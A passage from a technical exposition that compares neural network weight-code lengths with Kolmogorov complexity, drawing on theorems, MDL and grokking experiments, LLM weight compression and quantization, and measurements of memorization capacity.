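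The network also has to read the matrix. To read the entry in row i and column j, it multiplies the matrix by a list with a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere, which picks out column j. It then adds δ to row i and subtracts δ from every row. After a ReLU, only row i can be positive, and only if its entry is non-zero. The network loops over all rows and columns to copy the stored program into its context, then runs the program there by simulating a universal machine. For a matrix with b rows and b columns, the reading circuit needs only on the order of b weights.

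The theorem implies that the code is short too. Let N be the number of non-zero weights in the best setting. The sparse code takes N log₂ N bits plus at most a constant times N. With N close to K/log₂ K, log₂ N is about log₂ K − log₂ log₂ K, so

N log₂ N ≈ K × (1 − log₂ log₂ K / log₂ K).

As K grows, the fraction in the brackets goes to zero, and the extra term proportional to N becomes negligible compared with K. So L\*(f) is at most about K(f), and since it can't be below K(f) − c, the ratio L\*(f)/K(f) approaches 1. The difference in bits may still grow without limit, but more slowly than K(f).

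The ratio approaches 1 very slowly in this construction. The proof uses a matrix with n/(log₂ n)² rows and columns, rounded up. The table gives the resulting number of non-zero entries and the main term of the code length, not counting the weights that read the matrix and run the program.

| Program length n (bits) | n / log₂ n | Non-zero entries N | N log₂ N (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 50,000 | 375,000 | 6.9 million |
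| 1 billion | 33 million | 97 million | 2.6 billion |
| 1 trillion | 25 billion | 54 billion | 1.9 trillion |

For a program of a million bits, the code is almost seven times as long as the program, and even for a trillion bits it is almost twice as long. A different matrix size or a better code for the positions might lower these ratios, but the theorem alone doesn't give a tight estimate for networks of realistic size.

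The result also requires a network that can run for any length of time, with a growing memory and exact fractions for intermediate values. It comes from a preprint, and Musat reports that he used language models extensively to construct the proofs and checked every idea they proposed.

The main caveat is that the theorem is about the smallest possible weights. Musat proves that if the strength of the weight-decay penalty suits the complexity of the task, the best possible solution compresses the data about as well as the shortest program would, in the limit of very complex tasks. But gradient descent isn't guaranteed to reach this solution, and drawing weights at random doesn't work either. If we draw each network's weights independently from the same distribution, which may change with the network's size, then as the networks grow, either the expected number of non-zero weights grows without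 limit and small networks become vanishingly rare, or it stays bounded and almost none of the networks ever output anything.

### Compiling simple programs into layers

Networks without loops can also have short codes if the code can describe repeated layers briefly. In *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*, Chatterjee and Sudijono (2026) define a small programming language with whole-number variables, addition, comparisons, simple if statements and for loops. They translate each program into an ordinary ReLU network, with one unit for each variable and a few layers for each statement. For example, the network tests whether two variables are equal using the same combination of three ReLU units as the network for the partition problem.

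The number of passes through a for loop can depend on the input, but the network has a fixed number of layers. If no variable ever exceeds B, the network therefore contains B + 1 copies of the layers for the loop. Each copy first checks whether the loop should still be running. If not, it restores the old values of the variables, so the extra copies have no effect.

Their code describes the weights with ten symbols, including brackets that repeat a group of layers a given number of times. The copies are identical, so the code has to describe them only once and add the number of repetitions. For a program with L statements and V variables, the code has at most

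c L³V² log₂ B

symbols, where c is a constant. Their program for testing whether a number up to N is prime has L = 11, V = 9 and B = N². For N = 1,000,000, the bound is about 4.3 million symbols times c. The network itself is far larger. The program has three nested loops, and each repeats its layers 10¹² + 1 times, so the innermost layers occur more than 10³⁶ times.

This version of the converse is much weaker than the ones for universal networks. The bound grows as the cube of the program's length, although Chatterjee and Sudijono expect that a tighter bound is possible because most of the weights are zero. They also prove that some programs need a code of at least a constant times L log₂ B symbols.

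The factor log₂ B reconciles the bound with the counting argument. These networks always finish, so their code has its own version of gₙ, whose shortest code has at least 2ⁿ bits. If a program of fixed length in this language computes gₙ, its variables must therefore reach values whose length is on the order of 2ⁿ binary digits. A short program guarantees a short code only if it also works with numbers of moderate size.

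Chatterjee and Sudijono use the bound to estimate how well a network generalizes. Suppose a learner considers the networks that fit m random examples of a program's outputs and picks the one with the shortest code. That network's expected error is at most a constant times L³V² ln B / m. For the prime test, the expected error is at most proportional to (ln N)/m. The result assumes that the learner can find this network, and the paper gives no practical method for doing so.

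### Small circuits and small weights

If a network has no loops and its weight code doesn't exploit repetition, it makes more sense to compare the network with a circuit than with a program. Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, does this for residual networks (ResNets), in which each layer adds its output to its input. Both the circuits and the networks only have to approximate real-valued functions to within an error ε.

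Jacot measures a network by adding up the sizes of its weights, counting a weight more heavily if the output is more sensitive to it. If this sum is R, one can prune the network to on the order of R²/ε² connections without changing the output by more than about ε. For R = 100 and ε = 0.1, this leaves on the order of a million connections, however large the original network was. A small circuit can then approximate the function. Conversely, if small circuits approximate a function well, some ResNet approximates it with a small R.

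Going from a circuit to a ResNet and back can square the number of nodes in the worst case. If the best circuit has 1,000 nodes, the method may guarantee only one with a million. At about 2 log₂ s bits per node for a circuit of s nodes, the code would grow from about 20,000 bits to about 40 million. The theorem also requires the function to be sufficiently continuous, and it omits constants that depend on the numbers of inputs and outputs. Since pruning changes the function slightly, the result concerns lossy compression and doesn't bound L\*(f) for the exact function.

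A small circuit is also a stronger requirement than a short program. Jacot notes that searching for the smallest circuit is a poor substitute for searching for the shortest program roughly when the program's running time is much longer than its description. The function g₂₀ is an extreme case because its short program takes an enormous time to run.

Finding the smallest circuit is difficult too, and no known algorithm is much faster than trying them all. Jacot hopes that neural networks can help. If the required circuit size grows faster than 1/ε² as the error ε shrinks, a suitable measure of circuit complexity becomes convex up to a constant factor. This means that the complexity of an average of several functions is at most a constant times the average of their complexities. Convex problems are usually much easier to optimize. But Jacot has not proved that gradient descent finds a nearly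 minimal circuit, and he leaves that for future work.

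## Measured slack on tasks with a known short program

No program can compute K(f), but every program for f bounds it from above, and this is enough to put a lower limit on the slack. If we know a program of ℓ bits for f, then K(f) ≤ ℓ, so every weight setting w that computes f satisfies

L(w) − K(f) ≥ L(w) − ℓ.

The known program can also be another network. If w′ computes the same function as w and has a shorter code, then L\*(f) ≤ L(w′), so L(w) − L(w′) is a lower bound on L(w) − L\*(f), the part of the slack that better weights could remove. The comparison has no additive constant because both networks use the same interpreter.

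Two descriptions of exactly the same function are hard to find. A trained network usually follows the intended rule on the training inputs but departs from it elsewhere. Even where its answer is right, it may output a probability of 0.98 instead of 1. We can restrict the domain to inputs on which both descriptions agree and count only the most probable answer as the output. The resulting lower limit on the slack applies to this narrower function. Its complexity is at most that of the full function plus a constant, while the weight code is as long as before.

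### A transformer trained on parity

Shaw and colleagues trained a small transformer encoder to compute parity on 100,000 strings of 1 to 20 bits, then tested it on strings of 21 to 40 bits. For comparison, they wrote a procedure by hand and used the ALTA compiler to turn it into weights. The procedure moves through the string one position per layer and carries a parity bit that it flips at every 1. A 40-bit string therefore needs at least 40 layers, and their networks have 42.

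They measured the networks with the variational code from their second theorem, which describes each weight by a distribution, usually a bell curve. A weight's code length is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between this distribution and the prior, which is shared by all weights in its group. The divergence is zero if the two are equal and grows as the weight's own distribution becomes more specific. If the weight has an exact value, its code length is −log₂ of the probability that the prior gives that value. Suppose 900 of 1,000 weights are 0 and 100 are 1. With a prior that puts 90% on 0 and 10% on 1, the 1,000 weights together take 469 bits. This code shortens the description of the hand-built network even more, because that network uses only a few distinct values and all the weights that the procedure doesn't need are zero.

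In the table, "training answers" is the number of bits needed to encode the correct answers using the network's predictions. Adam and SGD are two versions of gradient descent.

| Starting weights | Training objective | Weight description (bits) | Training answers (bits) | Correct in training | Correct on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Fit to the data only | – | 25 | 100% | 56.4% |
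| Random | Total code length (Adam) | 2.8 million | 240 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Random | Total code length (SGD) | 2.4 million | 158,000 | – | 49.6% |
| Hand-built | Total code length | 870 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

Listing the 100,000 training answers directly would take 100,000 bits, so the weight description of 2.8 million bits is 28 times as long as the answers it helps to encode. The hand-built network has a far shorter total code length. Shaw and colleagues conclude that the objective favours the right solution but standard optimizers don't find it from random starting weights.

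The trained network's description is about 3,200 times as long as the hand-built network's, but this ratio doesn't measure the slack of a single function, because the trained network gets about 40% of the longer inputs wrong and so doesn't compute parity on them. Its wrong answers may depend on random digits left over from the start of training. If so, the shortest program for its function may be much longer than 870 bits.

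The figures are also variational code lengths, not values of L(w) for a single setting w. Writing out a setting drawn from the trained distribution, under the same prior and at any fixed precision, would take more bits on average than the divergence, because the divergence subtracts the entropy of the draw. Neither figure includes the bits needed to describe the prior.

We can compare the networks like for like if we restrict the domain to the training strings and count only the answers "odd" and "even". Both networks then compute the same function as the 160-bit Python program for parity. For this function, an exact weight setting drawn from the trained distribution has an average slack of at least about 2.8 million bits, provided that the setting still gets every training string right.

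A smaller network can also generate the weights of a larger one. The generator's weights and architecture together are a weight code for the larger network. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) applies this method to parity, among other things, and finds that it needs fewer trainable parameters than training the weights directly. The generated weights are also more regular. In one example, 7 of 80 components, or about 1,120 numbers, were enough to rebuild a matrix of 6,400 weights at 90% fidelity. The rebuilt matrix is only an approximation and may compute a different function. The generator reproduces the larger network's weights exactly, so the weight code gives a valid upper bound on K(f).

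### Copying four bits

Shaw and colleagues also ran a much smaller experiment in which the domain causes no trouble. A network with 4 inputs, 16 hidden units and 4 outputs had to copy its input. There are only 16 possible inputs, and the training data contained all of them. The researchers varied how heavily the objective counted the length of the weight description:

| Starting weights | Factor on description length | Weight description (bits) | Accuracy |
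|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1 | 2.9 | 54% |
| Random | 0.1 | 31.9 | 63% |
| Random | 0.01 | 224 | 100% |
| Random | 0.001 | 288 | 100% |
| Random | 0.0001 | 298 | 100% |
| Hand-built | 0.1 | 98.7 | 100% |

All four networks with 100% accuracy compute the same function once their outputs are rounded to 0 or 1. The shortest trained description is 125 bits longer than the hand-built one, so at least that much of its length is avoidable within the same family of networks. The Python program `lambda x: x` has 11 characters, or 88 bits, so the slack is at least 136 bits for the trained network and about 11 bits for the hand-built one. The network lengths are variational, so they only approximate L(w). At 32 bits each, the network's 148 parameters would take 4,736 bits.

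The small network also shows where the optimizer went wrong. The prior could have up to three peaks, and the hand-built solution uses narrow, separate ones. During training from random weights, the peaks merged into one, so every precise weight takes many bits to encode.

### Fractions as weights

Exact code lengths are available for networks that learn formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. The language aⁿbⁿ, for example, contains every string of n a's followed by n b's. The network reads a string one symbol at a time and gives a probability for each possible next symbol. After the first b, only one next symbol is correct at each step, and the network has to count to find it.

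Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, wrote each weight as a fraction. Their encoding uses one bit for the sign, then gives the numerator and the denominator, each in a self-delimiting code that writes 5 (101 in binary) as 1110101. The weight 2/5 takes 13 bits, with 1 for the sign, 5 for the 2 and 7 for the 5. The weight 0.02234, though smaller, is 1117/50,000 and takes 57 bits. The encoding also describes the whole architecture by listing the units, their connections and their activation functions, with 4 bits for a ReLU and 8 for a step function.

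The minimum description length principle (MDL) selects the network with the smallest sum of two lengths: the code for the network and the code for the training data given the network's predictions. Gradient descent can't minimize this sum, because each weight is encoded as a fraction, and a tiny change in the weight can make that fraction much longer or shorter. The search used a genetic algorithm instead. It started with 125,000 random networks without hidden units and repeatedly changed single features, such as a connection or the numerator of a weight, for 25,000 generations.

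With 500 training strings, this search found networks that handle aⁿbⁿ, aⁿbⁿcⁿ and correctly nested parentheses without error. With 400 examples, it also found one for binary addition, where the best of 84 standard recurrent configurations reached 79.4% accuracy. The networks were small enough for the researchers to prove them correct on every input, which establishes the function each one computes even though the domain is infinite. The search did not find an error-free network for strings with two types of brackets, where the best reached 99.3%.

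We can't put a lower limit on the slack of the smallest of these networks. In a later study, an exact network for aⁿbⁿ has a code of 139 bits. A Python program that predicts the next symbol after the first b has 51 characters, or 408 bits:

`lambda s: 'b' if s.count('a')>s.count('b') else '#'`

Here # marks the end of the string. The network's code is shorter because its interpreter already contains the units and the rules for connecting them. A known program gives a tighter upper bound only if it is shorter than the weight code.

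### Whether training finds the short solution

Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, compared a hand-built network for aⁿbⁿ with trained networks of the same architecture. All were three-cell LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which are recurrent networks with a built-in memory. In the hand-built network, the value of one cell goes up by 1 for each a and down by 1 for each b, which gives the right answer for every n. They trained the others in 3,360 configurations, varying the amount of data, the random initialization, the weight penalties and the stopping rule.

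The best trained network handled strings up to n = 72, although n never exceeded 21 in its training data. At n = 73, it began to accept strings with one b too few. The trained and hand-built networks had the same average prediction error on the training data to three digits. But the hand-built network had an MDL score of about 3,920 bits, while no setting the researchers tried near the trained network scored below about 5,880. Since the prediction errors are nearly equal, the difference of about 1,960 bits comes almost entirely from the weights.

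For n up to 72, both networks predict the same symbol at every step after the first b. The trained network's code is therefore at least about 1,960 bits longer than necessary on this domain. Lan and colleagues rounded the trained weights to fractions with denominators of at most 1,000, and this figure assumes that the rounding did not change the network's answers.

The hand-built network has the shorter code but much larger weights. Some are 127 or more, to push the LSTM's gates fully open or shut. The sum of its squared weights is in the hundreds of thousands, compared with a few hundred for the trained network, so a penalty on squared weights is lower for the trained network even though its code is longer. Musat's equivalence between small weights and short programs doesn't apply here, because it requires every weight to be a multiple of one fixed number, whereas a small weight in an LSTM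 can have many digits.

Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, used a genetic algorithm to minimize the MDL score, starting from exact networks for six languages, including nested addition formulas and a small fragment of English. In one version, the algorithm could change only the weights. In the other, it could also change the architecture.

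| Language | Exact network at the start (bits) | After changing weights only | After changing weights and architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 139 | 139 | 139 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 241 | 239 | 241 |
| Nested parentheses | 113 | 113 | 113 |
| Two types of brackets | 579 | 490 | 327 |
| Addition formulas | 967 | 635 | 431 |
| Fragment of English | 870 | 552 | 414 |

The second column of results contains some of the cleanest measurements of avoidable code length. For the two types of brackets and for addition formulas, the shorter networks encode both the training data and an exhaustive set of test strings in the same number of bits as the originals, to two decimals. Equal averages don't quite prove that the networks compute the same functions, but if they do, the original codes were at least 89 bits too long for the brackets and 332 for the formulas. Abudy and colleagues had built the addition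 network by hand, so even a careful human designer can leave a third of the code unnecessary. The larger savings from changing the architecture came partly from changing the function. With the changed architectures, the test strings for the brackets and for the fragment of English took about 2% more bits than the theoretical minimum.

Gradient descent moved in the opposite direction. For the three languages that have exact networks with only differentiable activation functions, Abudy and colleagues started gradient descent at the exact weights and ran it for 1,000 passes over the data. They used no penalty, a penalty on absolute weights (L1) or a penalty on squared weights (L2). These lengths cover only the weights:

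| Language | Exact weights (bits) | No penalty | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 274 | 5,524 | 5,854 | 5,610 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 599 | 20,043 | 20,541 | 19,909 |
| Nested parentheses | 148 | 4,876 | 5,138 | 4,874 |

Without a penalty, the code for aⁿbⁿ grew by 5,250 bits, while the code for the training data shrank by less than 3 bits, from 1,532.33 to 1,529.48. Small changes to the weights are enough to cause most of this growth. A weight of exactly 1 takes 7 bits to encode, but if training changes it to 0.9997, the fraction 9997/10,000 takes 59 bits.

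The predictions barely changed, and the network for aⁿbⁿ stayed within 0.2% of the best possible score on test strings. If we count only its most probable next symbol as the output, and that symbol is still correct after the first b, the network's code is about 5,250 bits longer than the function requires. If we instead count the exact probabilities as the output, the new digits are part of the function and raise K(f) too.

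Gradient descent therefore didn't keep the short solution even when it started there. This evidence comes from very small networks. The alternative, the genetic algorithm, used 252 processor cores for up to 48 hours per run, whereas the gradient descent experiments finished in under an hour on a personal computer.

### Code length during grokking

The experiments described so far measured code length at the end of training. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) tracked it throughout training in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*. In grokking, a network first gets all its training examples right but fails on examples it wasn't trained on, then learns to answer those correctly after many more training steps.

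The tasks were addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113. Each has 113², or 12,769, input pairs, and the networks trained on 20% or 30% of them. For addition, the Python program `lambda x, y: (x + y) % 113` is 208 bits long, while a table of all the answers takes about 87,000 bits. The attention and MLP matrices of the one-layer transformer for addition hold 196,608 weights, or 6.3 million bits at 32 bits each.

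Compressing the weights directly with the standard program bzip2 gave almost the same size throughout training, because most of their digits are random. DeMoss and colleagues therefore used lossy compression:

1. Replace each weight matrix with a product of thinner matrices, if this takes fewer numbers. A 128 × 512 matrix has 65,536 entries, but an approximation with 10 components takes only about 6,400 numbers.
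2. Round every number to the nearest multiple of a step size Δ.
3. Reject the result if the loss on the training data has changed by ε or more.
4. Compress the remaining numbers with bzip2 and record the file size.

An automatic search tried different values of Δ and numbers of components and kept the smallest file. The resulting files were 30 to 40 times smaller than those from simpler approaches.

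When training included penalties that keep the weights simple, the file size rose while the network memorized the training examples, peaked, and fell as the network began to answer examples outside the training set correctly. Without such penalties, the size stayed high and the network never generalized. The pattern was the same for different values of ε. The choice of compressor mattered more. With rounding alone, the files were about twice as large, and for addition and subtraction the rise and fall disappeared in networks trained with ordinary weight decay.

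The file size bounds the complexity of the coarsened network's function, which may differ from the original network's function. The main results use a generous tolerance of ε = 1. If the loss uses natural logarithms, a network that gives every correct answer a probability of only 37% has a loss of 1. The fall in file size also doesn't prove that K(f) fell, because an upper bound can drop while the quantity it bounds stays the same. Some of the fall is expected from the training method, because the penalty that DeMoss and colleagues propose pushes matrices towards fewer components, and their compressor exploits this.

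Once a network answers all 12,769 addition problems correctly at the end of training, a 208-bit program can produce the same answers, however long the network's weight code is. During memorization, the network's wrong answers to problems it hasn't memorized may require a much longer program, but nobody has a lower bound that would show this. The rise and fall is therefore consistent with the idea that the network replaces a complicated function with a simple one, but doesn't establish it.

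Even the smallest files were far longer than the Python program. DeMoss and colleagues put their file sizes into a formula that gives an upper bound on the error rate for new examples. For a network with no training errors, this bound is below 100%, and so useful, only if the file's length in bits is less than about twice the number of training examples, or about 5,100 bits for addition. None of their networks produced a useful bound, so every file for addition was more than 20 times as long as the program, unless the coarsening itself caused training errors.

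A newer method gives estimates for much larger networks, but they are not code lengths. In *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis*, Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues (2026) round each weight to a few bits and make one grid for each bit position, containing that bit from every weight. They cut each grid into 4 × 4 blocks and look up each block's estimated complexity in a table, which comes from running huge numbers of small Turing machines and counting how often they print each block. For each distinct block, they add the logarithm of the number of times it occurs to its complexity, then sum the results. They report that this estimate falls as networks learn, rises when they overfit, and follows the delayed generalization in grokking.

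The estimate records how often each block occurs but not where, so no decoder could recover the weights from it. It can also be far too low for large networks. There are only 65,536 different 4 × 4 blocks of bits. A grid of 100 million random bits almost certainly has no description much shorter than 100 million bits, but the estimate would reach that total only if the table assigned about 1,500 bits to each 16-bit block. The estimate can track regularity in the weights during training, but it doesn't bound the Kolmogorov complexity of the weights or of the function they compute.

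## How far the codes of large trained models can shrink

We compared the weight codes for parity and addition with short programs that compute the same functions, but nobody knows a short program that does what a large language model does. Compression can still shorten the model's weight code, and each shorter code for the same weights lowers the upper bound on K(f). A network that has memorized random training data must compute a complex function, which limits how far the code length can exceed K(f).

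### Lossless compression of released models

Many released language models store their weights in BF16, a 16-bit format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the mantissa. The weight 0.02, for example, is stored as 2⁻⁶ × (1 + 36/128), or about 0.02002, where the exponent bits give the −6 and the mantissa bits give the 36.

Zhang, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *70% Size, 100% Accuracy*, measured how much of this format recent models use. The signs and mantissas are spread almost evenly over all possible values. But of the 256 possible exponents, only about 40 occur, and a few of those account for most of the weights. In three models that *ZipServ* (2026) examined, the three most common exponents cover more than 67% of the weights, and the top seven cover over 95%.

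Zhang and colleagues' DFloat11 format keeps the sign and mantissa as they are and replaces the exponent with a Huffman code, a self-delimiting code that gives the shortest codewords to the most common exponents. The code's average length can't be less than the entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of weights with a given exponent. This entropy is about 2.6 bits, so a weight takes at least 1 + 2.6 + 7 = 10.6 bits on average.

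In practice, DFloat11 uses between 10.87 bits per weight (for Llama 3.1 405B) and 11.49 (for Gemma 2 9B), partly because it compresses only the main weight matrices. Llama 3.1 405B shrinks from 812 to 551 gigabytes, and its outputs remain identical to the last bit.

Newer methods save little more. *NeuralZip* (Bravo, Horváth and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods on 18 models. For OLMo 2 7B, its figures work out to 10.98 bits per weight for DFloat11, 10.69 for the older ZipNN, and 10.64 for NeuralZip, which gives common pairs of neighbouring exponents their own codewords. Grouping four neighbouring exponents would lower the entropy by between 0.016 and 0.43 bits per weight, depending on the model.

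The savings are modest because the finer digits of the weights look random, so a lossless code can't shorten them. The savings come from the exponents, which give each weight's rough size and can be compressed because most weights in a network have similar sizes. The amount saved also depends on the number format. According to *Huff-LLM* (2025), an earlier coder saved between 17% and 33%, and it saved more on BF16 than on FP16, which has fewer exponent bits. Much of the saving therefore comes from removing exponent bits that the weights didn't need.

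Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression*, nevertheless suggest that lossless coding could make models up to ten times smaller. For BF16 weights they find only 4 to 5 redundant bits out of 16, and the tenfold figure comes from weights already rounded to 4 bits. Shrinking those 4 bits tenfold would leave 0.4 bits per weight, which is possible only if at least 92% of the weights have the same value. Rounding this coarse has probably changed the function a great deal. For two more careful rounding methods, which give groups of weights their own scales, Tan and colleagues found that the codes were only 1.1 to 1.3 times as long as necessary.

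The same caution applies to the lowest figures for lossless coders. Schätzle and Püschel (2026), in *MINE*, compress a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose weights another method had already rounded to about 2.1 bits each. Their code uses 2.24 bits per weight and restores the rounded weights exactly, so it bounds the complexity of the rounded model's function, not that of the original.

The entropy of 10.6 bits per weight is a lower limit only for codes that treat each weight as a separate draw from the measured frequencies, although Tan and colleagues describe it as the number of bits that any lossless code needs. Weights from a pseudorandom generator, for example, can have just as high an entropy and still have a very short program. The entropy therefore doesn't give a lower bound on K(w), let alone on K(f).

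### A bound with a tolerance

The main lossy methods are quantization, which rounds the weights; pruning, which sets many of them to zero; and low-rank approximation, which replaces a matrix with a product of thinner ones. *Compression Trinity* (2026) recommends combining these methods because each has a limit when used alone.

The new weights w′ usually compute another function, so L(w′) is no longer an upper bound on K(f_w). It does bound a weaker quantity. Let d(f, g) be a measure of how much the outputs of f and g differ, averaged over a stated distribution of inputs. For a tolerance ε, we define

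K_ε(f) = the smallest K(g) among all functions g with d(f, g) ≤ ε.

If d(f_w, f_w′) ≤ ε, then f_w′ is one of the functions in this definition, so

K_ε(f_w) ≤ K(f_w′) ≤ L(w′) + c.

K_ε(f) is never larger than K(f), and it never increases as ε grows. Even a tiny ε can make it far smaller than K(f). Suppose f maps each of a million inputs to either 5 or 5 + 10⁻¹⁰, chosen by a separate coin toss for each input. K(f) is almost certainly about a million bits. With a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁰, the constant function 5 is close enough, and its program takes 88 bits. A short lossy code therefore doesn't show that the original function is simple.

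The choice of inputs matters as much as the tolerance. *Shifter Quantization* (2026) compares models on 147,900 predictions from a standard collection of Wikipedia text. If only those predictions counted, a table of the most probable token for each would be enough. At 17 bits per token, the table would take about 2.5 million bits, compared with billions for a model's weight code. The tolerance bound is informative only if d covers the whole range of texts that the model might receive, with the test set used as a sample to estimate d.

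### How much quantization changes the outputs

Benchmark accuracy is a poor choice for d, because a compressed model can give quite different outputs than the original and still score the same. Two better measures compare the probabilities that the original and compressed models assign to each possible next token. The first is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, also used to measure code length in the parity experiment. The second, from *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh, 2026), is the sum of the smaller of the two probabilities for each token, averaged over many positions in a text.

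For example, if the original model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the compressed model gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the sum is 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.9. The two models can therefore pick the same token 90% of the time if their random choices are coordinated as well as possible. The KL divergence is about 0.027.

Helcig and colleagues aim for 99% agreement. Their method, SLQ, first measures how much the outputs change when it rounds each group of layers to between 2 and 8 bits per weight. It then gives more bits to the sensitive layers and fewer to the others. They call the result "distribution-lossless", although it is lossy in the sense used here, since it changes the weights. The table compares it with two other recent methods, QTIP and YAQA:

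| Model | Method | Bits per weight | KL divergence | Token agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | SLQ | 5.59 | 0.004 | 99.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | QTIP | 4 | 0.0172 | 95.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | QTIP | 3 | 0.0510 | 91.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | YAQA | 4 | 0.0150 | 96.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | QTIP | 4 | 0.0244 | 95.4% |

Llama 3.1 8B has about 8.03 billion weights. Its BF16 code has 128 billion bits, and DFloat11 reduces this to 90 billion without changing the function. If the averages in the table apply to all the weights, K_ε is at most about 45 billion bits for a tolerance of 0.6% disagreement, and at most about 24 billion for 8.3%. The number of bits per weight needed for about 99% agreement varies between models. SLQ used 4.98 for Qwen3 32B and 6.55 for Llama 3.3 70B.

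These tolerances apply to each token, so differences accumulate over a long answer. If two models agree on each token with probability 0.99, they produce the same 100-token answer about 37% of the time. In a separate test, Helcig and colleagues gave Qwen3 8B and its 5.70-bit version the same texts, 6,531 tokens in total. The two models had the same most probable next token at 98.1% of positions, and the researchers describe the other cases as minor differences in style.

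Most of these changes would not have shown up in accuracy alone. The 4-bit QTIP version of Llama 3.3 70B keeps 99.9% of the original's average benchmark score, but its token agreement is only 95.4%. Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a test text, has a similar weakness. In the 4-bit comparisons in *ApexQuant* (2026), the methods differed by 8% in perplexity but by a factor of 3.5 in KL divergence.

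The KL divergence rises steeply as the number of bits falls. For Qwen3 8B, *INT v.s. FP* (2025) reports 0.00017 with an 8-bit integer format and 0.0156 with the corresponding 4-bit format, about 90 times as much. Such formats often round a network's intermediate values too, so the change in the weights may not account for all of the divergence. A small change in the weights can also cause a larger change in the outputs. *EntroPack* (2026) reports that a common 4.5-bit format changes an image generator's weights by 9.4% and its output by 25.8%.

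All these figures are upper bounds on K_ε, and a better code can lower them without changing the tolerance. For Llama 3.1 8B, Helcig and colleagues needed 7.0 bits per weight to reach 99% agreement when the grid of allowed values had to be symmetric around zero. If the weights in a group run from −0.8 to 1.2, such a grid has to run from −1.2 to 1.2 and wastes the values below −0.8. Fitting the grid to the actual range reduced this to 5.5 bits per weight for the same model and level of agreement.

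### Memorized random data as a lower bound

To limit the slack from above, we need a lower bound on K(f), and random data can supply one. Suppose coin tosses assign an answer of 0 or 1 to each of N inputs, and a network learns to reproduce all N answers. Given the list of inputs, a program for f can print the answers by running f on each input in turn. The complexity of the answers, given the inputs, is therefore at most K(f) plus a constant c. By the counting argument for strings, N coin tosses have a complexity below N − 20 with a probability of less than one in a million. So, almost certainly,

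K(f) ≥ N − 20 − c.

This is consistent with Chaitin's theorem, which rules out proofs that a particular string is complex. We know how these answers were chosen and that this method almost never produces a simple string, but that doesn't prove that these particular answers are complex.

The argument also works if the network has learned the data imperfectly. As in Suzuki and Wang's proof, the network's probabilities can serve as a code for the data. If the whole dataset takes C bits in this code, a program for f and those C bits together reproduce the N random bits. K(f) is therefore almost certainly at least N − C, minus a small constant. The difference N − C is the number of bits the network has memorized.

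Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues measured this number in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025). They trained GPT-2-style transformers from scratch, with 1 to 8 layers and between about 100,000 and 20 million weights. Each training sequence consisted of 64 tokens drawn independently and uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token contained 11 random bits and each sequence 704. They trained the models for a million steps on datasets of different sizes, with five random seeds for each dataset size.

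A model can memorize a small dataset completely. As datasets grow, the number of memorized bits levels off, and Morris and colleagues define the model's capacity as the maximum number of bits memorized across all dataset sizes. The table shows four of their 16 configurations. The last column is 16 divided by the number of memorized bits per weight.

| Layers | Width | Weights | Memorized bits | Bits per weight | Stored bits per memorized bit |
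|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 185,000 | 693,000 | 3.74 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 64 | 235,000 | 927,000 | 3.94 | 4.1 |
| 8 | 32 | 169,000 | 485,000 | 2.86 | 5.6 |
| 8 | 256 | 6.86 million | 25.1 million | 3.65 | 4.4 |

The average over all configurations is 3.51 bits per weight, and Morris and colleagues summarize their results as about 3.6. The largest model in the table memorized as much information as there is in about 36,000 complete sequences.

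### At most 4.4 times too long

If a network with P weights has memorized 3.6P random bits, K(f) is at least about 3.6P. Its BF16 code has 16P bits, so

L(w) / K(f) ≤ 16 / 3.6 ≈ 4.4.

The slack is at most 12.4 bits per weight, apart from the constant. The largest model in the table has a code of about 110 million bits and a slack of at most 85 million bits.

The true ratio may be much lower. Training doesn't always find the best weights, so the measured capacity is only a lower bound on what such a network can hold. K(f) also covers the exact probabilities for every possible input, not just the memorized data, and these probabilities can depend on digits of the weights that have no noticeable effect on the training sequences.

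Morris and colleagues also trained the same models with 32-bit weights. The average capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so most of the 16 extra bits store no training data. The limit on the ratio weakens to 32 / 3.83, or about 8.4. We can't conclude that the slack itself has doubled, because the extra digits may have made the exact function more complex.

The memorized bits also limit lossy compression. Any network that predicts the random sequences equally well must have a complexity of at least about 3.6P bits. A network quantized to 3 bits per weight can retain at most 3P of the memorized bits, so any quantization method that produces one must lose at least about 0.6 memorized bits per weight.

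These statements require truly random data, such as recorded coin tosses. If the tokens come from a pseudorandom generator, as they usually do, the dataset has a short program and the lower bound on K(f) fails. But training almost certainly can't recover the generator's seed, so we can expect a network to memorize as many bits of truly random data as of pseudorandom data. The limit of 4.4 applies to the network trained on truly random data.

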